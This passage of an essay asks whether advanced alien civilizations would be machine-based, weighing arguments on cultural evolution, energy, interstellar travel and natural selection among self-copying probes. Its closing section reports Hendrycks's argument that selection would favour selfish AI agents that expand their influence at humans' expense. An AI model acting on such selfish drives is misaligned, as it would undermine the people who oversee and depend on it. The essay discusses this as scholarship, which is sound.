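But a ban might also get harder to lift as it ages, as some religious laws have. If the 1% chance halves every century, all the chances add up to only 2%, and about 98% of societies never lift the ban. If those societies last as long as machine civilizations, biological civilizations outnumber machine ones by about 49 to one. Over long periods, the change is nearly certain only if its probability per century doesn't shrink too quickly, and nobody has data on that.

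The same pressure would continue after machines took over. Dick accepts that postbiological minds would keep evolving culturally, and he mentions Harold Morowitz's suggestion that "spirit" might be a stage beyond artificial intelligence. If whatever comes next still runs on built hardware, the claim that machine-based minds are prevalent is unaffected. Otherwise, the machine stage might be short too.

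### Schneider's argument

The philosopher Susan Schneider reaches a similar conclusion without a general law of culture. Her argument in Nautilus' *It May Not Feel Like Anything To Be an Alien* (2020), together with her interviews, has four premises:

1. Earth is a young planet, so the oldest civilizations could be billions of years older than ours.
2. Some of those civilizations survived their technological maturity.
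3. The change from biological to synthetic intelligence takes only a few hundred years, to judge from the human case.
4. Synthetic minds have far more room for improvement than brains, which skull size and metabolism limit.

She concludes that the greatest intelligences in the universe may well be postbiological. In Gizmodo's *If we ever meet aliens they'll probably be robots*, she calls her point about timing the "short window observation", which is much the same as Shostak's argument that thinking machines come soon after radio. Her argument requires only that some old civilizations survived and kept improving their minds, whereas Dick's depends on the claim that intelligence drives all cultural change.

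Schneider's conclusion can mean two things. In UConn Today's *Philosopher Ponders ‘Alien Minds’ for NASA*, she says that she claims only that "the most advanced civilizations" are likely to be postbiological. A galaxy could have 990 biological civilizations, all more advanced than ours, and 10 machine civilizations that are far cleverer still. Its most advanced civilizations would then be machines, even though 99% of its advanced civilizations would be biological. In *Alien minds*, Schneider (2015) makes both claims within two sentences, saying that she doesn't believe most advanced alien civilizations will be biological and that she expects the most sophisticated ones to be forms of artificial intelligence. The claim about the most advanced civilizations is much easier to defend, because a few societies going over to machine minds would be enough to make it true. It's also almost true by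 definition if "advanced" means cleverer than any brain could be.

She also uses "postbiological" broadly, to include a mind that becomes superintelligent through purely biological enhancement, though she says many people wouldn't call that mind an AI. A galaxy full of greatly enhanced biological brains would therefore fit her thesis, but by the hardware test it would count against the prevalence claim.

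The most useful part of her argument describes how the change could happen peacefully. In an interview with NASA, she suggests that it may be only "a blink of an eye in cosmic time" before we start to enhance our own intelligence and become partly or even fully synthetic. Engineers are already developing brain chips to treat memory disorders such as Alzheimer's disease. If the chips work well, healthy people may want better memories too, and their children may want faster reasoning. Each step looks like medicine or convenience. People who would fight a plan to replace humanity might never object to any single step, so gradual enhancement deals with moral resistance better than Dick's reply does.

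The change could still be slow. If each generation moved 5% of its remaining biological thinking onto hardware, half would have moved after 14 generations and 99% after about 90, or some 2,250 years at 25 years per generation. Even then these people would be hybrids. They might also choose to keep the last piece of brain for fear of losing consciousness without it. Schneider herself thinks engineers may find that silicon can't take over the conscious parts of the brain and that only a "chip" made from biological neurons will work. In that case enhancement could produce permanent hybrids, or brains built to order from living cells.

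### Replacement, enhancement and machines sent abroad

Machine minds could become common in at least three ways. Machines could replace their makers, either by force or by outliving them. The makers could enhance themselves until they become machines. Or the makers could remain biological and stay at home, but send thinking machines to other stars.

Miletić gives a reason to expect that even societies that dislike the idea of becoming machines would send machines into space. He accepts that we can't predict whether an alien culture would reject a postbiological future on religious or philosophical grounds. But he thinks the survival instinct will drive every intelligent species off its planet, and since space is lethal to carbon-based life, the most likely explorer is a thinking machine. A society could ban machine citizens and still send out machine probes. His appeal to survival is weaker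 than it looks, though, because a probe at another star doesn't help its makers survive an asteroid hitting their planet unless it prepares somewhere for them to go.

Whether any of this supports the prevalence claim depends on what one counts. The assumption behind the table is that most long-lived societies take the route at the top of the column and the rest stay biological.

| What one counts | Machines replace makers | Makers enhance themselves | Makers stay home and send machines |
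|---|---|---|---|
| Civilizations | Supports the claim | Supports it once tissue does no thinking | Does not, unless each machine settlement counts separately or the makers die out |
| Individual minds | Supports it only if the machines run very many separate minds | Supports it if people stay separate and about as numerous | Supports it only if thinking probes outnumber living people |
| Energy use | Supports it if machine societies use at least as much as biological ones | The same | Supports it only if the machines abroad use more than the living people at home |
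| Star systems occupied | Supports it if machines spread at least as widely as biological societies | The same | Supports it |
| Chance of first detection | Depends on which societies are brighter | The same | Depends on whether the probes or the home world are easier to see |

Enhancement does well on most of these counts because it preserves the population, turning ten billion biological people into ten billion machine people. Replacement might leave one machine mind in place of ten billion biological ones. If a society sends out probes, the number of machine minds depends on how far the probes get. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so one thinking probe at each would outnumber ten billion makers by ten to one. If the probes had reached only the nearest million stars, the makers would outnumber them by 10,000 to one.

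Dick's later wording would make the claim easier to satisfy. In a passage that Miletić quotes, Dick describes a postbiological universe as one in which artificial intelligence has "augmented, replaced or substituted" flesh-and-blood intelligence. "Augmented" covers people with living brains and a few implants. If they count, a society could become postbiological within a few decades of its first good brain chip, even if machines did not do most of its thinking.

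### How much one planet can prove

All of this evidence comes from Earth. The preface of NASA's *Cosmos and Culture*, which reprints Dick's paper, says that researchers on cultural evolution have yet to think beyond their "planetary sample-of-one". Schneider bases her estimate of a few hundred years for the change to machine minds on "the only example we have", but humans haven't made that change, so she is projecting from an unfinished process.

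Humans have built capable machines, which gives us one trial for estimating the share of technological societies that do so. If we start by assuming that this share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, one success in one trial makes it 95% likely that the share is above 22%. This result is informative but weak, and it depends on the starting assumption. We have no completed trials for the share of societies in which machines take the place of their makers, so the same calculation only returns the starting assumption.

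Events on Earth up to late 2026 support the premise that capable machines follow soon after radio. In 1994 Tipler predicted a machine at least as intelligent as a human in "about thirty-odd years", or roughly now. When Schneider first published her Nautilus essay in 2016, she could point to machine champions at chess, Go and Jeopardy. Ten years later, general-purpose systems also write working software and prove mathematical theorems, about 125 years after the first radio and 80 after the first electronic computers. None of this shows machines replacing their makers. People still own the machines, build the chips and supply the electricity. A society could have the same record at this point whether it was going to keep its machines as tools for the next ten million years or hand everything over to them in a century.

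The philosophy blog Conscious Entities doubts that even the human trend will last. In a reply to Schneider, it points out that Egypt and China, two of the longest-lived cultures on Earth, were very stable and sometimes let their technology decline. Egypt never again built pyramids as large as the Old Kingdom's, and China abandoned its ocean-going junks. Only the West since the Renaissance has innovated steadily for long, and these five hundred years may be an anomaly. The blog suggests that alien societies may resemble ancient Egypt and have lived comfortably for millions of years without discovering electricity.

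An alien society like Egypt's wouldn't affect Dick's ratio, because the Drake equation doesn't count a society without radio as a technological civilization. The objection is more serious for societies that develop radio and then stall. Suppose that bursts of innovation last 500 years on average, with the same chance of ending in any year, and that it takes 200 years to get from radio to thinking machines. About a third of societies with radio would then stall before building a thinking machine. If those societies stalled for good and lasted as long as machine civilizations, and all the others went over to machine minds, machine civilizations would outnumber stalled ones by only two to one. But if a stalled society started innovating again after 100,000 years on average, and machine civilizations lasted a billion years, the ratio would be roughly 30,000 to one. So the objection works only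 if some societies with radio stall for about as long as machine civilizations last, and neither Egypt nor China stalled for anything close to that long.

### Other technological histories

Alien technology might also take a different course from ours. Döbler (2020), in *The concept of developmental relativity*, observes that SETI often assumes that species converge in behaviour and technology. He argues that even if they do, two species can communicate only if their technologies are in step, which isn't guaranteed. Wright reads him as also questioning the assumption of a common path. Vinn traces that assumption to the start of modern SETI in 1959, when Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison proposed listening for narrow-band radio signals. Their proposal took for granted that advanced beings would share our technological trajectory and our interest in talking.

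Differences in when species develop technology matter much more for radio contact than for how common machine minds are. If one species abandons radio 5,000 years before another invents it, they may never exchange a message. But if one species builds thinking machines 5,000 years after another, and both then last a billion years as machines, the delay makes almost no difference to the prevalence of machine minds.

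The prevalence claim is doubtful only if many long-lived societies never build thinking machines. Dick treats radio and computers as arriving almost together, as they did on Earth. But the first radio transmitters used sparks rather than valves or transistors, so a society could have radio without being close to building a computer. It might be far better at biology than at electronics, and spend its first 10,000 years with radio improving its own brains. Dick's point that brain structure limits genetic engineering is about the human brain, and an alien brain might be easier to enlarge. Such a society would fully satisfy the Intelligence Principle while staying biological. Whether it would ever switch to hardware depends on how much better hardware is and whether anyone there wants the improvement.

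### Whether intelligence needs living matter

If only living matter can think, no society can go over to machine minds. Dick assumes that engineers can build machines functionally equivalent to human intelligence. He admits that philosophers such as John Searle dispute this, but expects the assumption to prove "increasingly true in direct proportion to the time available". A billion years of engineering can overcome a great deal of difficulty, but more time won't help if building such machines is impossible.

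Much of this dispute is about whether machines can be conscious, which isn't the same as whether they can be intelligent. In the UConn Today interview, Schneider rejects biological naturalism, the view that something special about our biology makes us feel awake and alive. Even if that view is right, a machine without feelings could still outthink its makers. Conscious Entities compares a simulated mind to a simulated stomach, which wouldn't digest anything. The comparison may work for feelings, but not for problem-solving, because the product of problem-solving is information, and a chess move worked out by a computer is a real chess move.

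*Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness* considers it likely that entities with complex, sophisticated behaviour have arisen or will arise many times in the observable universe, in diverse materials. No observation of aliens supports this yet, but machines on Earth already do some of the things that people once thought required a brain. However, Conscious Entities suggests that the human brain may be the smallest and most economical device for its job. If living tissue is the most efficient way to do everything a brain does, societies could build thinking machines and still have good reason to leave most of their thinking to brains.

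## Where machines would have the advantage over biological minds, and where not

Whether machines are fitter than living things depends on the environment and the resources available there. Centauri Dreams' *The Goodness of the Universe* (2021) predicts that machines will become smarter, faster, more sustainable and less dependent on resources than our biology. But if ten goats and ten self-copying robots were left on a grassy island, the goats could eat the grass and might number a hundred after five years. The robots would need purified silicon and copper wire to copy themselves, so there would still be ten of them, or fewer. On an airless asteroid rich in metal, the goats would die within minutes, while the robots would at least have some raw material.

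The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev said in a 1981 interview that "electronic life is better". Jaime Green quotes him in The Daily Beast's *Have Aliens Evolved Into Intelligent Machines?* and agrees that it is better for travelling between the stars, a narrower claim that is much easier to defend.

### The two compared trait by trait

The table compares humans with machines of the mid-2020s. Most figures are approximate. A gray is a unit of absorbed radiation, equal to one joule per kilogram.

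| Trait | Humans | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of signals | Up to 100 metres a second in nerves | 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre |
| Copying a trained mind | Impossible; a new person takes 20 years to raise and educate | Minutes, if spare hardware exists |
| Lifespan | 122 years at most so far | 5 to 10 years for typical hardware, but software can move to new hardware |
| Vacuum | Unconscious in about 15 seconds | Can work indefinitely, but must radiate its heat away |
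| Harmful radiation dose | 4 gray kills about half of untreated people | 100 gray for many ordinary chips, 1,000 or more for hardened ones |
| Acceleration | 9 g for some seconds | Over 10,000 g for electronics in guided artillery shells |
| Energy per basic operation | 10⁻¹⁴ joules per signal across a synapse | 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 8-bit operation |
| Self-repair | Heals most wounds and constantly replaces proteins | Very little without outside help |
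| Needed to make another | Food, water, air and other people | Mines, chemical plants, chip factories and power stations |

Machines can send signals much faster than brains can. A nerve signal takes at least 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. In that time, light in a fibre travels 300 kilometres, so a signal could cross a machine the size of a small country as quickly as a nerve signal crosses the brain. The advantage shrinks as the machine grows. A signal would take over 16 minutes to cross a machine as wide as Earth's orbit. The astronomer Milan Ćirković cites such delays, along with noise and limited bandwidth, to argue that advanced civilizations would stay compact (*Against the Empire*, 2008).

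Copying is also fast. A mind stored as a trillion one-byte numbers would take 80 seconds to send over a link that carries 100 gigabits a second. A human baby inherits none of what its parents learned. But the copy can't think until it has hardware to run on. If factories take two years to double the stock of robots, the population of robot minds also takes two years to double, however fast the files move. Even at the peak growth rate of the 1960s, the human population would have taken about 33 years to double.

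Long life also depends on factories, because a machine mind could outlive its hardware by millions of years only if an industry kept replacing worn-out parts. Kardashev thought that electronic people would occasionally trade in their bodies for new models, which somebody would have to build. The memory devices that Hasler and Marr (2013) describe in *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* are rated to retain data for ten years.

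This dependence on industry is the machines' greatest weakness. The most advanced chip-printing equipment contains about 100,000 parts, and a chip factory also needs very pure chemicals and a great deal of electricity. Humans lived without smelting metal for most of their roughly 300,000 years as a species. If a war destroyed all industry on a planet, a few thousand surviving farmers could repopulate it, while the surviving machines would run only until their parts wore out. In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Hossaini (2025) proposes engineering standards that prohibit AI systems from harvesting energy directly from their environment, so that they remain dependent on people for power.

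Machines tolerate radiation better than people do, but they aren't immune to it. Tolley (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, notes that robotic probes need radiation-hardened chips near Jupiter's inner moons. Some living things tolerate as much radiation as those chips. The bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans* survives about 5,000 gray because it can piece its broken DNA back together, though nobody knows how to give a brain that ability.

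Machines usually need someone else to repair them. When a memory chip failed on the space probe Voyager 1 in 2023, the probe began sending gibberish. Engineers on Earth solved the problem the next year by moving the affected code to other parts of the probe's memory.

### A voyage of 420 years

Hester (2016), in *Waiting for Skynet*, thinks a biological civilization might decide interstellar travel isn't worth the effort, but that the calculation would be very different for machines. The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so the trip at 1% of the speed of light would take 420 years, or about 17 human generations.

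A crew of 500, each eating 0.6 kilograms of dry food a day, would need 46,000 tonnes for the journey, so they would have to farm on board. Their ship might weigh 100,000 tonnes. At 3,000 kilometres a second, each kilogram has a kinetic energy of ½v², or 4.5 × 10¹² joules. The ship would therefore need 4.5 × 10²⁰ joules to reach that speed, roughly three quarters of the energy humanity now uses in a year. A one-tonne machine that lay dormant until it arrived would need 1/100,000 as much, about what a large power station generates in 52 days. Both would need more energy to slow down on arrival.

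Radiation adds to the machines' advantage. On its way to Mars, the Curiosity rover measured a dose of about 0.66 sieverts a year (sieverts adjust a dose for the harm it does to living tissue). NASA's limit for an astronaut's whole career is 0.6. The crew would therefore need thick shielding, which adds to the ship's weight. The unadjusted dose over 420 years at that rate would be about 75 gray, which is dangerous for ordinary chips but far below what hardened ones can take. Frozen embryos would save the weight of the farms, but they would need heavy shielding too, because frozen cells can't repair themselves and 75 gray would kill them. Machines would also have to raise the children.

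The machine's advantage isn't certain, though. The machine has to start up after 420 years, and nobody has restarted a computer after even a fifth of that time. Its advantage would also be smaller on a faster trip. At 10% of the speed of light the trip takes 42 years, so someone who left at 25 would arrive at 67, though each kilogram would need a hundred times as much energy as at 1%.

### Scharf's argument from energy

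The astrobiologist Caleb Scharf accepts much of this. He told Green that biology is too vulnerable to radiation and long travel times for interstellar journeys, but that a machine era isn't inevitable. His essay "Where Do Minds Belong?" (Scharf, 2016) is the best-known case for biology. In a passage that the blog Afflictor quotes, he concedes that a machine might live forever, copy itself perfectly and redesign itself for a new environment in a single generation. But he objects that machine minds may use too much energy.

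The human brain runs on about 20 watts. Scharf says that matching it would take computers about a billion times more efficient than the limit that digital technology seemed to be approaching. With the technology of 2016, one uploaded mind would need about 19 billion watts, roughly the power of the Three Gorges Dam, the world's largest hydroelectric plant. Uploading all 7.3 billion people then alive would take 140,000 petawatts, or 800 times the sunlight that reaches the top of Earth's atmosphere (*A power shortage*, 2016). Scharf suggests that a civilization might respond by returning to "a quieter but more efficient, organic existence", and that intelligence may have moved back and forth between biology and machines for aeons.

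Aeon's *Now it's time to prepare for the Machinocene* (2016) draws the opposite conclusion from the same 20 watts, treating the brain's small power supply as a constraint that machines would escape. A mind that runs on so little power has an advantage if energy is scarce, but being unable to use more puts it at a disadvantage if energy is plentiful.

Scharf's factor of a billion matches the upper estimate from Hasler and Marr, who put biological efficiency at 100 million to a billion times the limit for digital computing. Comparing a brain with today's hardware requires guessing how many operations the brain performs per second. In 1989, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's estimates ranged from 10¹³ to 10¹⁶. In 2023, Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology put the figure at 10¹⁸ (IFLScience's *The Human Brain Runs on 20 Watts of Power*).

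El Capitan, the fastest supercomputer of 2025, performs about 60 billion high-precision operations a second per watt. Nvidia's B200, an AI chip in wide use in 2026, performs about 4.5 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt at its peak.

| Operations a second in a brain | Power at El Capitan's efficiency | Power at the B200's efficiency | B200 power compared with the brain's 20 watts |
|---|---|---|---|
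| 10¹³ | 170 watts | 2.2 watts | One ninth |
| 10¹⁶ | 170 kilowatts | 2.2 kilowatts | 110 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 17 megawatts | 220 kilowatts | 11,000 times |

Even the highest figure in the table, 17 megawatts, is about a thousand times lower than Scharf's. The B200 figures leave out cooling and the connections between chips, and real programs rarely reach peak speed. Neurons also do more than 8-bit multiplication, and a faithful upload might have to simulate the chemistry inside each cell, which could take far more than 10¹⁸ operations a second. So these figures don't prove that an upload's power needs would be manageable, but they do show that the factor of a billion is unreliable.

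Experiments with neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons, give a more direct comparison. *Benchmarking Neuromorphic Hardware and Its Energy Expenditure* found the brain about 10,000 times more energy-efficient than an analogue chip of this kind. The chip was made with an old manufacturing process. A modern process would make it about 50 times more efficient, but the brain would still be ahead by a factor of about 200. Hasler and Marr, however, think analogue circuits could become as efficient as biology.

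An artificial mind also doesn't have to imitate a brain. In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg (2016) argues that an AI designed from scratch could work directly with high-level ideas instead of simulating billions of firing neurons, so its energy needs may have little to do with the brain's. A pocket calculator, for example, uses far less power to do long division than a person does. Scharf's numbers therefore apply mostly to uploads, which are only one kind of machine mind.

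### How far both are from the physical limit

Physics sets a minimum energy use for some operations. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, this Landauer limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

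The physicist Karlheinz Meier calculated that one signal across a synapse uses 10⁻¹⁴ joules, according to Sandberg's blog (*Energetics of the brain and AI*). That is about three million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. An 8-bit operation on a B200 uses over 70 million times the limit. Each probably erases more than one bit, so these ratios somewhat overstate the waste, but both leave a great deal of room for improvement. No known law of physics prevents a machine from becoming much more efficient than a brain. The limit doesn't apply to reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, but nobody has built a large one.

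Machines can also run at temperatures too low for brains. The Landauer limit at 30 kelvin is a tenth of what it is at 300, so a machine working at the limit could do ten times as much computation with each joule. But a surface at 30 kelvin radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the machine would have to compute a thousand times more slowly for each square metre of radiator. Running cold would therefore suit a machine with plenty of time and room, but it would be a handicap in a fast-moving contest.

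### What remains of the case for biology

Energy efficiency matters less in space than on Earth. The 140,000 petawatts that Scharf calculates for running uploads of all human minds is less than a millionth of the Sun's output. A civilization that built solar collectors in space could power even uploads this inefficient.

On a planet's surface, where room to collect sunlight is limited, a fair comparison counts the sunlight needed to grow food, which removes much of the brain's advantage in energy efficiency. A person's whole body uses about 100 watts. Even if crops stored 1% of the sunlight that fell on them as food, which is generous, each person would need 10,000 watts of sunlight. Solar panels that are 20% efficient would turn the same sunlight into 2,000 watts of electricity, about enough to run a mind of 10¹⁶ operations a second on B200 chips.

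The better argument for biology is that living tissue is efficient, adaptable and robust at the same time, and builds itself out of common materials. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, Chirimuuta thinks we don't yet know how brain-like hardware must be to match this combination. She argues that if thinking depends heavily on the properties of living cells, brain-inspired computing will have to merge with synthetic biology. Some engineers are already researching chips that use living neural tissue, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Chips With Neural Tissue Aim to Make AI More Energy Efficient*. If they succeed, a machine civilization could return to biology simply because its engineers wanted a better computer.

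### Whether intelligence itself would last

All of this assumes that intelligence remains useful. Karl Schroeder imagines otherwise in his 2002 novel *Permanence*, and Ćirković's essay of the same name examines the idea as a serious answer to the Fermi question. The idea depends on adaptationism, the view that natural selection explains most traits of living things. On this view, a species keeps intelligence only while it helps the species survive and reproduce.

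Schroeder's characters compare humans with crocodiles. People could live in a swamp with clever equipment, or drain it. But over thousands or millions of years, wars, uprisings and system failures would stop the equipment working, and each time the crocodiles would return, because they only need to swim and eat. In the novel's account, conscious thought exists to deal with the unforeseen. We throw a stone without thinking about ballistics, and a species that had fully mastered physics might maintain its machines just as thoughtlessly. Eventually its descendants would fit their surroundings so well that they needed neither tools nor culture. This happens to every starfaring species in the novel, including one that tried hard to prevent it.

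This contradicts Dick's view that a society endangers itself by neglecting its intelligence. Evolution on Earth gives some support to this objection. Fish that live in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, which use energy and no longer help them. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so natural selection would probably shrink it if intelligence stopped helping people survive and reproduce.

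Ćirković sees weaknesses in the idea. A civilization could set up several layers of safeguards and keep rebuilding them. If each safeguard had an independent 1% chance of failing in any century and was repaired by the century's end, three would fail together about once in 100 million years, and five about once in a trillion years. The safeguards would have to be independent, though, and a religious war might destroy all of them at once. Ćirković also points out that adaptationism explains mass extinctions poorly, because survival in them depends more on luck than on good genes.

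Competition could favour simple machines over intelligent ones if machines copied themselves with variations, though not everyone expects them to do so. A simple robot in an asteroid belt, for example, might gather sunlight and metal, build copies of itself and do nothing else. If such robots displaced thinking machines, machines would have outcompeted biological minds, but the galaxy would contain very little intelligence of any kind.

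In *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018), Ćirković argues that in a broad range of scenarios the postbiological stage wouldn't be final. Civilizations would reintegrate with the living universe, understood more broadly than it is today, until nobody could distinguish the products of their culture from nature. This differs from Scharf's proposal, in which the return to biology is a way to save energy. Either change would shorten the machine stage. If that stage lasted ten million years and the next a billion, only about one in a hundred of the civilizations that had left the biological stage would be machine-based at any moment.

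### Displacement and coexistence

A mind can be better than its rival in every respect without driving it out. When two species depend on the same scarce resource, the one that can live on less of it usually multiplies until too little is left for the other. But species that need different resources can coexist indefinitely, as whales and cattle do, even though whales are much bigger and stronger.

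Tolley expects this kind of separation. He doesn't think robots will displace humans on Earth in the foreseeable future, but he expects them to mine asteroids, build their own colonies and reach other stars first. Biological and machine civilizations might then share a planetary system, each dominant in its own part. Human settlers who reached another star later might find that robots had already developed it and didn't want to share it.

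Machines might not want living planets. Air & Space's *SETI and the Rise of the Machines* suggests that they might settle near very bright stars or black holes. Ćirković calculates in *Against the Empire* that the gravitational field of a dead star holds at least ten times as much useful energy as the star released by fusion. A civilization that used this energy would not need farmland.

Both kinds of mind need energy and matter, and while they share a planet they also need land. Energy is the easiest to share. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so machines could leave Earth its share and still collect nearly all of the light. They would have to do so deliberately, because a dense swarm of solar collectors inside Earth's orbit would freeze the planet unless its builders left a gap for sunlight to reach it.

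Matter is plentiful too. All the living things on Earth contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and the dwarf planet Ceres has more than a million times that mass. Machines that could mine Ceres would therefore have little reason to take apart forests for raw material.

Machines and people could compete much more closely for land. A hectare of good wheat yields about five tonnes a year, worth $1,000 at $200 a tonne. A solar farm on the same hectare might produce 100 kilowatts on average, worth about $26,000 a year at three cents a kilowatt-hour. Solar panels cost far more than seed, but if machines would buy any amount of electricity at that price, they could outbid people for farmland without being hostile to them.

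Machines currently use a small share of the world's electricity. IEEE Spectrum reports a projection that AI's energy demand will double in five years and reach 3% of the world's electricity, or about 0.1 terawatts. If demand kept doubling every five years, it would exceed all the sunlight that reaches Earth in a little over a century. Long before then, the machines' growth would have to slow or move into space. Meanwhile, what happens to the farmland depends largely on who owns it, and people can refuse to sell.

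## Whether natural selection would act on machines

Machines could displace biological minds without evolving, just by being better built. How they turned out after a million years would depend on what had changed them, and writers disagree about whether natural selection would play any part. Rees and Livio say in Scientific American that it wouldn't, which is why they think machines needn't be aggressive or expansionist. They expect machines to keep evolving faster than Darwinian evolution allows, but they don't explain what would stop selection. Presumably machines would redesign themselves deliberately instead of waiting for useful mutations.

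The opposite view is that any machine that spreads across the galaxy must evolve by natural selection. If a machine civilization were 1,000 light years wide, news from one edge would take at least 1,000 years to reach the other. Meanwhile, its outposts would encounter different stars, ores and dangers, and would have to adapt to keep building copies. They would slowly diverge, and some would leave more copies than others. On this view, only a machine that stayed at home could avoid natural selection.

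This argument assumes too quickly that offspring would inherit a probe's adaptations. A probe near a dim star might build bigger solar panels than one near a bright star even though both run the same program, just as liver cells and skin cells differ although they carry the same genes. If both probes then give their offspring the original program, the offspring don't inherit the difference. Selection can act on such changes only when probes pass them on. Probes would often have good reason to do so, because telling their offspring how to refine an unfamiliar ore, for example, would save them years of experiments.

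A bigger problem with Rees and Livio's view is that deliberate choices can be inherited too. Suppose that, after careful thought, 999 machine civilizations choose quiet contemplation and never copy themselves, while one chooses to found colonies that share its taste for founding colonies. If the expansionist civilizations double in number every 10,000 years, there will be 1,024 of them after 100,000 years, and they will be the majority. This is natural selection even though no program mutated at random, because the colonies inherited a taste that led them to leave more copies.

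Something similar can happen even if no machine ever copies itself. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that a population can undergo Darwinian evolution when its members only persist or disappear. If 500 careful machines each have a 1% chance of destruction per century, and 500 careless ones a 5% chance, about 183 careful machines and three careless ones will remain after 10,000 years. Most biologists wouldn't call this natural selection, which they think requires reproduction. This process would favour Rees and Livio's contemplative machines if a quiet life is safe. In this example, though, it only removes existing types and never produces new ones.

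The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum, in *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2020), argues that natural selection is the only known process that can produce complex life without a designer, so it should operate wherever there is life. Artificial life is a possible exception. A designer can accept a worse machine for a while in order to reach a better one, but natural selection can't favour a harmful change because it will be useful in ten generations. A machine can also give its offspring whatever it has learned. Once natural selection had produced the first designer, intelligence could therefore go on improving without it. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, likewise say that if we traced a designed alien back through its designers, we would almost certainly arrive at natural selection.

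That is a good argument that machines could improve without selection, but selection could still act on them. Design replaces random mutation as the source of new types, and some of those types may still leave more copies than others.

### How accurately a machine could copy itself

Random mutation is the easiest source of variation to stop. Suppose that a machine's program has n bits, that each copying changes any given bit with probability e, and that a line of descent is g generations long. The chance that the program is still unchanged at the end is

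(1 − e)^(n·g) ≈ exp(−e·n·g)

The table shows the results for a program of a billion bits (125 megabytes) after a million generations. This is a long line of descent, since probes that travelled ten light years per generation would cross the whole galaxy in 10,000 generations.

| Error rate per bit (e) | Average number of changed bits | Chance of an unchanged copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 100,000 | Practically 0 |
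| 10⁻¹⁵ | 1 | 37% |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻¹⁵ | Practically 100% |

The first row roughly matches what living cells achieve. Boudry and Friederich cite an error rate of about one in 100,000 for basic DNA copying, which proofreading and repair reduce to one in ten billion or less.

A machine can greatly reduce errors by storing several copies of its program. If it keeps seven copies and takes a majority vote on each bit, a bit comes out wrong only when at least four copies are wrong in the same place. With an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ in each copy, the chance is about 35 × (10⁻¹⁰)⁴, or 3.5 × 10⁻³⁹. Even if the chance were 10⁻³⁰, and 100 billion lines of descent, one for every star in a galaxy, each ran for a million generations, the chance that even one bit had changed in any of them would be about one in 10,000. The calculation assumes that errors in the seven copies are independent,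 so a fault in the circuit that counts the votes could still introduce errors.

Error correction doesn't prevent deliberate redesign. A machine can write itself a better program and then protect the new version with the same seven copies. Its makers could forbid redesign, but their machines would then still be running the first version, with all its mistakes, a million generations later.

Identical programs can also interpret a goal differently. Suppose every probe is instructed to protect its makers' descendants. One settlement meets uploaded copies of the makers and decides that they count as descendants, while another meets only biological people and never considers the question. The first builds computers to house billions of uploads, and the second builds farms. If each settlement sends its records out with its offspring, the two interpretations become inherited traits, and the one that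 leads to more settlements will spread, even though the original program hasn't changed.

Accurate copying can even help selection once there are several designs. If one machine's design leaves 1% more copies per generation than the others, the ratio of its descendants to theirs grows about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations. Error correction preserves the design throughout that time, whereas inaccurate copying might ruin it.

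### Probes that mutate

A perfect program isn't much use to a probe that can no longer build parts accurately. The biologist Axel Kowald argued in 2015, in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, that the errors of self-replicating probes would feed on themselves. A worn machine tool makes slightly misshapen parts, and tools built from those parts are worse still. The chemist Leslie Orgel had applied the same idea to ageing cells. In its simplest form, if E is the share of faulty parts in one generation, the share in the next is

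E′ = R + α·E

where R is the share of faults that even a perfect tool would produce and α is the number of new faults that each old one causes. If R is 0.1% and α is 0.5, the share of faulty parts settles at 0.2%. If α is 1.1, it grows about tenfold every 24 generations until nothing works.

Kowald argues that α won't stay safely low, because accuracy takes time and materials. He thinks that with limited resources and lifespans, the best design for a probe always leads to such a breakdown, so each civilization would have only a small region of probes around it. Living cells give a reason to doubt this. They face the same feedback, since proteins help to make other proteins, but life has continued for more than three billion years because lines with too many errors die out and healthier ones replace them. Probes could survive in the same way, but natural selection would then act on them. Alternatively,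 they could measure every new part against the stored plan and discard the bad ones.

If probes did mutate and survive, some might find it easier to take refined metal from other probes than to mine it. The astrophysicist Duncan Forgan modelled this in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2019) with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for animals such as hares and lynxes. For x prey and y predators in one place, the equations are

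dx/dt = a·x − b·x·y

dy/dt = c·x·y − d·y

Prey multiply at rate a and predators die off at rate d. The x·y terms describe their meetings, which remove prey and feed predators. The populations balance when there are d/c prey and a/b predators. Faster-breeding prey therefore end up supporting more predators, while the number of prey stays the same.

Forgan modelled predator and prey probes travelling through a network of stars. Depending on how the probes grew and moved, their numbers either rose and fell in cycles or became stable. In many of the stable outcomes a large population of prey survived, so predators wouldn't clear the galaxy of probes. His model starts with both kinds already present, so it doesn't show whether mutation would produce them.

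### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument that selection would act on machines is about an earlier stage, when their makers are still in charge. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) writes about AI on Earth, but most of his reasoning would apply to any makers who compete with each other. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in the development of AI and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

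He uses the term "selfish traits" quite broadly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks (2023)*, which draws heavily on his paper, defines them as traits that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build cleverer AIs that are harder to understand is selfish in this sense, whatever its motives.

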